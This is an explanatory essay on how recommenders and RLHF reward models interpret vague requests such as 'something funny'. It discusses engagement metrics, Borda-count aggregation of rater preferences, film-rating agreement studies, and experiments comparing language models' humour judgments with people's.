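In general, when the content that maximises engagement isn't the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered her question. Engagement is a good guide to what is best for her if nothing is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value. People who choose one feature film for the evening are probably closer to those conditions than people scrolling through clips. A service that has learned the meaning of "funny"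 from watch time on clips may therefore answer a request for something funny with whatever is hardest to switch off.

Companies do notice some of this. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the full version of the essay the Institute excerpted, says the items with the highest predicted engagement are very often clickbait, spam or scams. Such content drives users away, and platforms would rather keep their users than maximise clicks, so they often add measures of quality to the ranking. A fall in visitors can therefore be a sign that a platform's long sessions aren't doing people much good.

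The argument depends only on people sometimes watching more than they wanted to, and most people will recognise such cases. One could still object to treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's true ones, since someone who watches forty silly clips after a miserable day may not regret any of them.

Users can also push back by refusing what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to people who try to steer the algorithm. For example, a listener opens a music app at work wanting something calm, but songs by her favourite singer would distract her and keep her listening longer. Her reflective self decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive self decides how long to continue. If she would listen to eight of the singer's songs but only four calm ones, an app that maximises listening will keep offering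 the singer's songs unless she refuses them more than half the time.

With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. People who don't plan that far end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that a small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan. This supports having a "not interested" button, provided the service acts on it, which only field tests can establish.

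### Accurate predictions and stale tastes

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's tastes stay the same however much she watches. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, describes a model in which tastes change. The full paper, *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026), assumes that people come to like an unfamiliar style as they get used to it and then tire of it, so their enjoyment follows an inverted U.

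In an invented example, a viewer enjoys slapstick at 6 out of 10 and has never seen a dry satire. She would rate her first four satires 3, 4, 6 and 8. A service that shows her two satires gets scores of 3 and 4, both below the 6 for slapstick, so it stops showing them. Even if it predicted both scores perfectly, she now gets slapstick every night until her enjoyment of it falls to 4, and she never reaches the fourth satire, which she would have rated 8.

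Knight identifies two causes. A service may correctly model how tastes develop but test its recommendations over weeks or months, when tastes take years to change. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of an item's fixed quality and ignore how its own past recommendations have changed what people are used to. Its forecasts then come true only because it keeps recommending the same things, which Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. For example, the service may play a good item until people are sick of it, and play a worse item just often enough to confirm that it is worse. Because it never rests the good item, it never collects the data that would show people enjoy it again after a break.

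Less accurate predictions can therefore increase enjoyment in the long run, up to a point, because the mistakes introduce people to unfamiliar styles and let them hear overplayed ones less often. Knight would prefer services to do this on purpose, by exploring more, running longer tests and tracking how familiar each person already is with a style. The result comes from equations and simulations, not from following real listeners for years. It also has little bearing on a single evening, when a viewer who wants something funny gains nothing from a random mistake.

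Random error can also make a service more conservative. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) considers a service that measures taste imperfectly in a population with a majority and a minority. If errors are equally likely in both directions, recommendations become more concentrated and the two groups' welfare more unequal. Suppose 80% of viewers want slapstick, 20% want satire, and the service classifies each viewer correctly 70% of the time. Satire fans classified correctly make up 14% of all viewers (0.2 × 0.7), while slapstick fans misclassified as satire fans make up 24% (0.8 × 0.3). Most viewers classified as satire fans therefore want slapstick, so the service recommends slapstick to everyone and the satire fans never get what they want. The errors leave the service with too little evidence to depart from the majority's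 taste, whereas in Knight's model they lead it to try new things.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

An assistant that knows nothing about the viewer has to fall back on a default, and that default comes partly from other people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train assistants, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, links scores to choices:

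P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences. Any disagreement between them counts as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is or whether they were picturing an evening with children. They proved that when there is hidden context, the scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the alternatives.

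Suppose raters compare three answers to "something funny": a slapstick film, a sitcom and a satire. 55% rank slapstick first, the sitcom second and the satire third, and the other 45% rank them in the reverse order. Slapstick beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its Borda count, the average of those two rates, is 0.55. The sitcom beats the satire 55% of the time and slapstick 45% of the time, so it scores 0.50. The satire scores 0.45. Slapstick has the highest score, but an assistant that always recommends it gives 45% of the raters their last choice.

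The voting rule isn't to blame in this case, since an ordinary majority vote would also choose slapstick. The trouble is that everyone gets the same answer. The sitcom would at least be nobody's last choice, but small changes in the raters' views decide whether it wins:

| Raters' rankings, best first | Slapstick | Sitcom | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% slapstick, sitcom, satire; 45% satire, sitcom, slapstick | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
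| 45% slapstick, sitcom, satire; 45% satire, sitcom, slapstick; 10% sitcom, slapstick, satire | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| 55% slapstick, sitcom, satire; 45% sitcom, satire, slapstick | 0.55 | **0.725** | 0.225 |

In the middle row, the sitcom wins although only 10% of raters like it best. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda counts favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics of the rule have long complained that this rewards blandness. The complaint has some force for humour, because inoffensive jokes often fail to make anyone laugh.

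In the bottom row, slapstick beats both rivals head to head but still loses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes this failure of Borda counts. Without the satire in the comparisons, slapstick would have won 55 to 45. Halpern and colleagues warn that this kind of sensitivity matters for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, because the number of copies can affect the scores. The slapstick fans could also win by falsely claiming to like the sitcom least. If they all did so, the sitcom's count would fall to 0.45 and slapstick's 0.55 would be the highest.

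Developers can change the rule, sometimes without meaning to. Before training, many replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats. Slapstick would win the bottom row under that rule.

All these results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Real reward models learn from a small sample and have to generalise, so their scores will only roughly follow a Borda count.

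Training the assistant on the scores can turn a narrow lead into a wide one. In the first row of the table, slapstick's fitted score is only about 0.13 higher than the sitcom's, which is about 0.13 higher than the satire's. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If an assistant starts by suggesting each film a third of the time and β is 10, training makes it suggest slapstick 75% of the time and the satire 5%, although the satire is the favourite of 45% of raters.

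Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose the 55% value slapstick at 0.6 and the satire at 0.5, while the 45% find slapstick insulting and value it at 0 and the satire at 1. The average value is then 0.33 for slapstick and 0.725 for the satire, but slapstick still wins the comparison by 55 to 45. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants that learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. They prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings could hand control to the people with the most extreme ones.

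Pooling does harm mainly when there is sense subjectivity. It does no harm when the hidden differences are only noise, because the scores normally put answers in the right order of average value if every answer gets the same kind of random error. Degree subjectivity is also fairly harmless, because people who rank films similarly will mostly agree about which of two is funnier.

Two 2026 papers question whether raters' choices are worth adding up. *Hidden Consensus* asks what pooled comparisons measure when several answers to a prompt are acceptable, as is normal with a vague request. A rater who would happily watch either of two films still has to pick one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some choices express a stable preference, some express one the rater formed while answering, and some express none. It adds that developers have no tools yet to tell these apart.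 If many choices express no preference, a fairer voting rule won't help much.

### What the remedies need

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one and doesn't require the raters' identities. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons favoured the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, without labelling which were which. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers and attributed the rest to hidden context. In one version of the method, the answers' share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but 0.53 for the mixture, which shows that the method detected the conflict without labels.

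A cautious developer can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. The team tried this with prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, and the cautious version did so 13% of the time. Caution reduced accuracy at judging helpfulness only from 68% to 66%. In comedy, the same caution would keep the assistant away from jokes that some people find insulting, but it could also lead back to the bland sitcom. The method also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can't represent the fact that the people who love the slapstick are the same people who dislike the satire.

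To give both groups what they like, the system needs evidence about the person asking. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their comparisons. In the 55–45 example, one comparison would be enough if people always answered correctly. If they answer correctly 80% of the time and a viewer picks the satire over the slapstick, the probability that she is a satire fan rises from 0.45 to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.11), or about 0.77. This approach requires some feedback from each new user and training data that record which comparisons came from the same person. It also misses changes in the occasion, such as whether the viewer's children are with her tonight.

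The remaining option is to give weight to what people say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they meant to stay. If the viewer of funny clips meant to watch five on average but watched eight, the three extra clips imply a moreishness of 0.75. A platform could also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Survey answers are scarce, so the platform can use them to find out where engagement is a good guide, and rely on its plentiful behavioural data there. It shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted time, because that time is also zero for people who never open the app.

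All of this works only if the people surveyed know what they want, report it accurately and resemble the users who ignore the survey. The service also has to decide how much weight to give a statement that conflicts with behaviour. A viewer who says she likes documentaries but plays sitcoms every evening may be too tired by then for the films she would value more, or she may think documentaries sound better in a survey. The service might find out which by asking her the next morning whether she was glad she watched the sitcom, but not by collecting more data on what she plays.

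## Rating studies: whether people mean the same thing by "funny"

A service that ranks funny films in the same order for everyone relies on viewers meaning roughly the same thing by "funny". To test this, researchers need many people to judge how funny the same films are, separately from how much they like them. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou collected such judgments for 60 words. Göpfert and colleagues used those judgments, along with tags from MovieLens, to test whether a program can learn what each person means by a word.

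### Sorting films against an anchor

Balog and colleagues took their words from over 500 conversations in which people described their taste in films. They searched for sentences containing "more", "less" or "too" and removed expressions that even humans struggled to interpret, which left 173 soft attributes. They then drew 60 of these at random, with more frequent ones more likely to be picked.

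The raters were 100 native English speakers in the United States and Canada, who first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each word, a rater then compared up to ten films she had seen with another she had seen, called the anchor. She dragged each film into one of three boxes: less funny than the anchor, about as funny, or more funny.

One task yields many comparisons, because every film in the "more" box beats the anchor and everything in the other two boxes. A rater who puts four films in "less", three in "about the same" and three in "more" produces 40 comparisons with a winner. Nearly every rater did one task per word. The 5,991 tasks gave about 250,000 comparisons, about a fifth of them ties.

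Raters in this design don't have to decide whether a film counts as funny, so differences in where they draw the line can't affect the result. They also consider the word "funny" for every film they are shown, whereas people who tag films tend to use a few obvious labels and tag popular films more often.

The results probably overstate how well people agree in general. Balog and colleagues had dropped the most confusing expressions, and their raters came from two countries with much the same cinema. The researchers also chose raters with a record of high-quality labelling. If earlier employers measured quality by agreement with other workers, as is common, people who use a word in an unusual sense were less likely to take part.

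### What a score of 0.949 means

To measure agreement, Balog and colleagues took every pair of films that more than one rater had compared for the same word. Let p_more be the share of those raters who found the first film funnier, p_less the share who found it less funny, and p_same the share who found the two about equal. The agreement score for the pair is:

agreement = p_more × (p_more + p_same) + p_less × (p_less + p_same) + p_same

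A word's score is the average over its pairs. Because the three shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to:

agreement = 1 − 2 × p_more × p_less

Most pairs had only two raters. If both prefer the same film, or if either calls the films equal, the score is 1. If they contradict each other, each share is ½ and the score is 1 − 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5. Two raters each picking a film at random would contradict each other half the time and average 0.75.

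Balog and colleagues' description in words is stricter than their formula. They describe the score as the fraction of rater pairs who don't contradict each other, which would be 0 for two raters in conflict. The formula gives 0.5 because it also, in effect, compares each rater with herself. To recover the rate of contradiction between two raters, subtract the score from 1 and double the result:

| Word | Agreement score | Rate of contradiction (approximate) |
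|---|---|---|
| scary | 0.962 | 8% |
| funny | 0.949 | 10% |
| violent | 0.946 | 11% |
| romantic | 0.885 | 23% |
| original | 0.808 | 38% |
| entertaining | 0.796 | 41% |
| boring | 0.791 | 42% |
| overrated | 0.766 | 47% |
| (coin-flipping) | 0.75 | 50% |

Balog and colleagues were surprised that raters agreed so well on "funny", about as well as on "violent", because "funny" can describe slapstick or the odd characters and plots of much British comedy. Agreement on "overrated" was close to chance. Several of the words with the least agreement mostly express whether the speaker liked the film, so a recommender can better answer a request for "something entertaining" from the viewer's own predicted ratings than from other people's use of the word.

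A 10% rate of contradiction limits how much the common senses of "funny" can differ. Suppose half the raters use one sense, half use another, and nobody makes mistakes. Two randomly chosen raters will use different senses half the time, so a 10% contradiction rate means the two senses order about 20% of film pairs differently. This fits what Radlinski and colleagues expect, which is that different senses of a word will agree much more than two unrelated attributes would.

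A small minority of raters could still mean something quite different by "funny". If a tenth of raters do, two random raters will mean different things 18% of the time. The minority could then rank 57% of pairs differently from the majority, and random raters would still contradict each other only 10% of the time. A service that relies on the average score would often misread that minority.

The raters did each task only once, so the contradictions may also come from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and repeated each question. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so two people with identical concepts and this level of consistency would contradict each other 12% of the time. That is more often than Balog and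 colleagues' raters contradicted each other over "funny", though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

In Marti and colleagues' study, any two people agreed on only about half the answers. After allowing for inconsistency, the team estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Judging what a finch resembles differs from using the word "finch", so the estimate may not apply to everyday speech. Participants also overestimated how many others would answer as they did. A viewer who makes the same mistake about "funny" will see no need to explain what she means.

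### Ranking films by a word

Balog and colleagues then tested how well a program can rank films by funniness or any other soft attribute. They scored each ranking with a correlation, which is the number of film pairs it orders as people did minus the number it orders the other way, divided by the total. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

They first ran a conventional test with MovieLens tags. For each of 82 tags, a program had to rank the films that many users had given the tag (about six on average) above the roughly 215 films that nobody had given it. They then tested the same programs on the raters' comparisons, counting a pair double if one film was in the "less" box and the other in the "more" box.

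| Method | Tag test | Raters' comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Searching film reviews for the word | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| Learning a direction from the search results | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.19 to 0.20 |
| Learning a direction from raters' comparisons | not tested | 0.485 |

A simple search through reviews puts about 90% of pairs in the right order on the tag test, but only about 56% on the raters' comparisons, barely better than chance. The two tests also rank the methods in opposite order, so a developer who relied on the tag test would pick the worse one. Reviews can identify films that are famous for being violent, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two fairly violent films is more violent.

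The best method learned from some raters' comparisons and predicted those of others, getting about 74% of the weighted pairs right. Judgments from about 20 raters per word brought it close to its best performance, so a service could learn a shared meaning for a new word from fairly little data.

No shared ranking can satisfy two raters who contradict each other. If 47% of rater pairs conflict, as with "overrated", even an ideal ranking is wrong for at least 23.5% of judgments, and its correlation can't exceed about 0.53. The maximum is about 0.90 for "funny" and averages about 0.75 across the 19 words whose agreement scores Balog and colleagues published, or slightly more if clear differences count double. Their method did worse on words with less agreement, which they took as a reason to learn what each person means by a word.

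A developer would like to know in advance which words need that. Holter and colleagues have a language model write ten ways to measure a description, then calculate how much the ten differ. For their 50 descriptions of essays, the results correlated at 0.74 with people's ratings of how many interpretations each description allowed. It is less clear that such a measure would predict disagreement over films, because "funny" allows many interpretations, but a farce is funnier than a war film under most of them.

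### Learning a direction for a word

The direction that Göpfert and colleagues look for in the embeddings is a concept activation vector. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers search inside a network for a direction that corresponds to a concept such as stripes, then check how much stripes matter when the network recognises a zebra. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, a 2025 paper, still uses such directions for words like "funny", in research on generating artificial conversations for recommenders.

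Göpfert and colleagues compare two ways of finding the direction. The simpler one, logistic regression, pools everyone's tags and looks for a direction that separates the films people tagged "funny" from those they tagged with other words. It works poorly when people have different thresholds for calling a film funny. Suppose three films have funniness 1, 2 and 3. One viewer tags only the third as funny, and another tags the second and third. In the pooled data, the second film is an example of both funny and unfunny.

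The alternative compares films only within each viewer's own tags. The stricter viewer's tags imply that film 3 is funnier than films 1 and 2, while the other viewer's imply that films 2 and 3 are funnier than film 1. All four statements fit a single order. For each such pair, training tries to reduce a penalty:

penalty = log(1 + e^−(score of tagged film − score of untagged film))

The penalty is 0.69 when the two films have equal scores, 0.13 when the tagged film leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the direction to reduce the total penalty, which produces an order that most viewers' tags support.

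Göpfert and colleagues set each viewer's threshold for "funny" where it misclassifies the fewest of her past tags. If she tagged films scoring 1.8 and 2.4 as funny but not films scoring 0.9 and 1.2, any threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 fits her tags, and they suggest using the midpoint, 1.5. Most people have tagged very little, so these thresholds are rough. Göpfert and colleagues left it to later research to refine them by asking users questions.

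For differences of sense, the method divides viewers into groups and learns a separate direction for each:

1. Start with some division of the viewers into groups.
2. Learn a direction from the tags of each group.
3. Move each viewer to the group whose direction orders the most of her film pairs correctly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing or the improvement becomes negligible.

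To choose the number of senses, the program starts with one and adds more until another brings little improvement. A new viewer who has tagged a satire as funny, but not a slapstick film, would join the group whose direction ranks satire higher. One viewer's tags are too few to define her own direction, so grouping lets the system use other people's tags as well.

### Tests with known answers

Real tagging data doesn't record what each person meant by a tag, so Göpfert and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated users. They gave one tag three senses and assigned each user one of them. With a single direction for the tag, the method ordered 62% of the test pairs correctly. With separate directions for different groups of users, it ordered 92% correctly. For two tags that everyone used in the same sense, accuracy was 99% either way.

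The simulation suited the method well because each user had exactly one of the three senses, and her enjoyment of films depended only on that sense. Radlinski and colleagues expect real senses to overlap, which would make them harder to separate.

The team then made a more realistic test from MovieLens. They took real uses of the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor", kept only one of the three tags for each person, and relabelled them all "funny". The researchers knew which original tag each person had used, but the program was not given that information. Grouping raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.87.

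Some of that gain came from the extra flexibility of having several directions. Göpfert and colleagues warn that grouping can improve accuracy even when a word has only one sense, by fitting chance patterns in the data. For example, grouping raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.59 for an artificial tag based on whether a film was released in an odd or even year, which has no separate senses to find. The gain for the artificial "funny" tag was about twice as large, so the method seems to recover part of the difference between satire and parody.

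### Tests on the raters' comparisons

Göpfert and colleagues checked their results independently against the judgments of Balog and colleagues' raters. Directions learned from MovieLens tags had a correlation of about 0.2 with the raters' judgments of 36 words, roughly the same as Balog and colleagues' directions from review searches. Allowing several senses per word raised the correlation to as much as 0.39. When Göpfert and colleagues learned the directions from the raters' own comparisons, the correlation was 0.523 with one sense per word and 0.667 with several. They concluded that differences in the sense raters give a word are a major factor in the ratings.

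That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the test of directions learned from tags, the team assigned each rater to the sense that best explained how she had sorted the films, then scored the method on those same judgments. They describe no other procedure for the test that reached 0.667. Choosing the best of several directions after seeing the answers will raise the score even if the directions differ only by chance. Each word had about four senses on average. With four directions, if a rater's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.14, choosing the best would raise her score by about 0.14, which is the gain the team reported.

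The number of senses is also suspicious. The analysis found about three or more for all 60 words, including "animated", and it is hard to think of three things people might mean by an animated film. A fairer test would use half of a rater's comparisons to choose a sense for her and the other half to score it.

Göpfert and colleagues also concluded that threshold differences play a small role in these data, since logistic regression, which ignores them, did as well as the alternative. But the raters only compared films and never said whether any one film was funny. The result therefore suggests that differences between taggers' thresholds did little to worsen the learned directions, but it can't show how much thresholds vary when people ask for "something funny".

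### Why agreement and prediction seem to conflict

"Funny" is one of the words that Balog and colleagues' raters agreed on most. But when Göpfert and colleagues predicted 13 MovieLens tags, "funny" was the hardest to predict under all six training methods. Logistic regression was right 68.9% of the time for "funny" and 83.1% for "sci-fi". Göpfert and colleagues took this as a sign that "funny" is among the most subjective of the 13 tags.

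Different thresholds don't seem to be the main reason that accuracy is lower for "funny" than for "sci-fi". Thresholds affect tags but not comparisons, so if they were the main reason, comparing films within each viewer's own tags should have closed most of the gap. This method's accuracy was 0.775 for "funny" and 0.905 for "sci-fi", so the gap barely narrowed. Both figures were higher than with logistic regression, but that is poor evidence about thresholds, because accuracy for logistic regression is the share of tagging decisions predicted correctly, while accuracy for the comparison method is the share of film pairs ordered correctly. The comparison method also scored higher in a simulation where everyone had the same threshold.

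Counting ties as agreement could have inflated the raters' score, but the effect for "funny" is tiny because only 10 of the 672 repeated comparisons behind the score were ties. In the full data, one-fifth of comparisons were ties, and Balog and colleagues don't explain the difference. The low figure is still plausible, because if a fifth of the repeated comparisons had been ties, coin-flipping would have scored about 0.84, and every word in their low-agreement group would have scored below chance.

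Easy film pairs probably did more to raise agreement. A list of 300 popular films includes broad comedies, horror films and war dramas, and hardly anyone would dispute that the comedies are funnier. If four-fifths of the pairs were obvious to everyone and raters chose at random on the rest, they would contradict each other only 10% of the time. Balog and colleagues also used scores from review searches to try to give each rater films ranging from a poor fit for the word to a good one. For most words, those scores hardly matched raters' judgments, so this selection probably mattered less than the variety of the films.

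Research on other kinds of humour supports this explanation. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) measured how much people agreed about tweets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.57 on whether a tweet was humorous but only 0.16 on how funny it was. On a similar scale, the film raters' agreement on "funny" would be about 0.8. *ExPUNations* (2022) found the same pattern with English puns, where people agreed moderately on whether a text was a joke and less on how funny it was.

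*We Are Humor Beings* (2015) found a similar result for cartoon scenes. Ten people's ratings of the same scene varied more when it was funny (a standard deviation of 1.09) than when it was unfunny (0.73). Part of that difference may come from the rating scale, since ratings of a scene that nobody finds funny bunch together at the bottom.

Easy pairs explain why people agreed so well, but sparse tagging better explains why the tag was so hard to predict. Prediction can involve easy pairs too, such as a film tagged "funny" and a war drama that the same user tagged "bleak". MovieLens has far fewer tags than ratings, and the method counts a film as a negative example of "funny" if the user tagged it only with other words. Someone who tags a film "parody" has probably noticed that it is funny and chosen a more exact word, but the method still counts the film as unfunny for her. "Sci-fi" has fewer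 substitutes, so a missing "sci-fi" tag is better evidence that the film isn't science fiction.

Another check by Göpfert and colleagues also shows that a tag can be hard to predict without any disagreement about its meaning. They created artificial tags for four genres, copying the genre from the catalogue so that the tags didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Logistic regression reached 0.77 for horror and 0.69 for both fantasy and romance, but only 0.52 for comedy, about the same as for the meaningless odd-year tag. Comparing films within each user's tags raised comedy to 0.62, still well below horror at 0.79. Comedy may be hard to detect in ratings because people who like one comedy don't reliably like others, or because comedies are so common that many of the supposed negative examples were comedies too.

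So low accuracy on the "funny" tag is weak evidence that people use the word in different senses, and the high agreement among raters is weak evidence that they don't. People mostly agree on which films are comedies or close to it. But a viewer who asks for something funny expects a comedy and needs the system to choose well among comedies, and neither study measured agreement within that group. Balog and colleagues' data are public, so other researchers could recalculate the agreement score using only pairs of comedies. To identify the senses, they would also have to ask raters what made each film funny.

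### Using a direction to respond to "funnier"

Göpfert and colleagues also used simulated viewers to test whether the directions help a system respond to critiques. In each round, the system showed ten films, and the viewer either accepted one or asked for more or less of some attribute. After a critique, the system moved its estimate of her taste along that attribute's direction and showed ten new films. The step got smaller each time she repeated the same kind of critique.

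The recommendations improved and then levelled off over up to 25 rounds. They improved faster and ended up better when the directions were more accurate. When the simulated viewers used a word in different senses and preferred a moderate amount of an attribute, the system did better with a separate direction for each sense.

They also ran a version with MovieLens data. They treated the embeddings of people who had rated at least 50 films as those people's true tastes, then restarted the system with no information about them. Recommendations improved here too, but the simulated viewers used each word with exactly the meaning the system had learned, which ruled out misunderstandings. The team acknowledged that this gave the system an advantage and called for tests with real users' critiques.

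A real system would also have to decide how large a change to make. As Balog and colleagues note, someone who asks for a "less violent" film after a very violent one probably doesn't want a film with no violence. They suggest using the films that raters put in the "about the same" box to estimate the smallest difference people notice. Raters put an average of 2.6 films in that box for "funny" and 4.6 for "long". They could tell most films apart by how funny they were, so a system would have to exclude fewer films as too similar to the current one when asked for "funnier" than when asked for "longer".

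## Comparison studies: whether language models pick what people find funny

When someone asks an assistant for "something funny" without giving details, the assistant has to rely on its default idea of what is funny. Researchers can test that default by giving language models and people the same jokes and counting how often they pick the same one. In the film ratings, raters probably agreed so well because many of the comparisons were easy. In the joke tests, every option is meant to be funny, which is more like the choice a viewer wants help with when picking a comedy.

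### Ten cards and one player

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately crude party game in which players fill a gap in a sentence with a funny card. In the online version that supplied the data, a player sees a prompt and ten punchline cards and picks the funniest. The researchers gave the models 4,947 rounds that people had played for fun, showing them each round twice and shuffling the cards in between.

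The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.2. They matched the player's choice 13 to 18% of the time, with Claude highest. Random picks would match 10% of the time. All five models did worse than a rule that ignored the prompt and always picked the card with the best record among other players, which scored 19.11%.

The models' choices matched each other more often than they matched the players'. Two models chose the same card in 21.4 to 44.9% of rounds, and a model repeated its choice in 49.5% (GPT) to 63.3% (Grok). Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models have partly converged on a sense of humour that differs from people's.

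The match rates alone don't establish that. Each round records one player's choice, and the data can't show how often a second player would have picked the same card. Without that figure, nobody knows the best possible score. A system that knows nothing about the player can do no better than pick the card that most players would choose, and basic probability puts limits on how well that works:

chance that two players agree ≤ best possible score ≤ √(chance that two players agree)

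If two players would agree 15% of the time, the best possible score is between 15% and 39%. The popularity rule scores 19%, so the maximum is at least that high. Claude's 18% could be close to the maximum or less than half of it. Agreement about jokes can be low. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people judged 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them.

Models with an ordinary sense of humour can also agree with each other much more often than people do. Suppose 20% of players would pick one card and the rest would split evenly over the other nine. Two players would then agree about 11% of the time. Two models that both picked the favourite would agree with each other every time and with a player 20% of the time.

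The comparison with the popularity rule is better evidence of a real difference, since it shows that the models often missed the players' favourites. But the rule had an advantage because it was based on which cards these players liked in 84,110 other rounds. The models had no examples of players' choices, and their instructions were to pick the funniest card, not the one a player would choose.

### Favourite positions and favourite topics

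Some of the models' choices depended more on a card's place in the list than on the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card, Grok the last, and Claude the early ones. Four of the models chose bodily humour more often than the players did (31 to 40% of picks, against 21%). GPT was closer to the players, at 24%, but chose sexual jokes less often than they did. All five models picked fewer cards than the players about politics and society (6 to 8%, against 14%) and about identity (3 to 5%, against 10%). Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from some of the jokes players enjoy.

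To measure the effect of these habits, the team used a simple formula to predict each model's choices from the cards' topics and positions, without the prompt. It correctly predicted 36% of Grok's choices, 35% of DeepSeek's, 34% of Gemini's, 24% of Claude's and 17% of GPT's, compared with 10% for random guessing.

People's choices may not depend much on the prompt either. A more elaborate program, trained on the text of both the prompt and the punchlines, correctly predicted 19.77% of players' choices, hardly better than the popularity rule.

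Position bias probably reduced the agreement between models, although Fettach and colleagues list it as one of the causes. They compared one model's first run with another model's second run, which had the cards in a different order, so two models that both tended to pick the third card would usually have picked different jokes. A shared tendency to pick certain topics could have raised agreement.

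The team also checked whether the models matched one group's humour well despite the low average. Among 824 players with known identities, they found no sign of large differences by gender, politics or other demographic traits, though the groups were too small to reveal subtle ones.

The companies have since replaced all five models, so the scores describe assistants at the start of 2026. The leaning towards bodily humour may also be specific to this game, since the models' instructions allowed profanity.

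### Learning the taste of one audience

A model can do better if it learns from the audience it is choosing for. *The New Yorker* runs a weekly contest in which readers submit captions for a cartoon, usually more than 6,000, and rate how funny they are. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues gave models a description of a cartoon and two of its captions, and asked which caption was funnier. In the easier test, one caption had finished in the top ten and the other around 1,000th. In the harder test, one had finished in the thirties and the other just below 300th.

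Understanding the jokes was not the models' main weakness. An expert judged that over 85% of the explanations written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, captured why a caption was funny. Giving these explanations to another model, GPT-4o, raised its score on the easier test only from 73% to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. They wrote nine, including the contest's editor and a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York reading the magazine. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4o scored 73.5% with no persona and between 71.5% and 76.5% with one. The best persona's gain of three points, or six pairs, is about what chance could produce when nine are tried. Another model, o3-mini, did worse with every persona than with none. On the full test set, GPT-4o scored only 67.3% with the best persona and the explanations.

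Longer personas may work better. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) replaced short demographic descriptions with invented life stories several paragraphs long. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between captions 20 times in each of 49 contests. With the life stories, it chose the readers' favourite 59.8% of the time, up from 52.0%, a gain too large to attribute to chance. The caption it chose most often was the readers' favourite in 59.2% of contests, up from 51.0%, a difference of only four contests.

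Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, made much more difference. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 caption pairs from 279 other contests and compared it with five experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts who follow the contest.

| | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the best prompt | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 63.2% |
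| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

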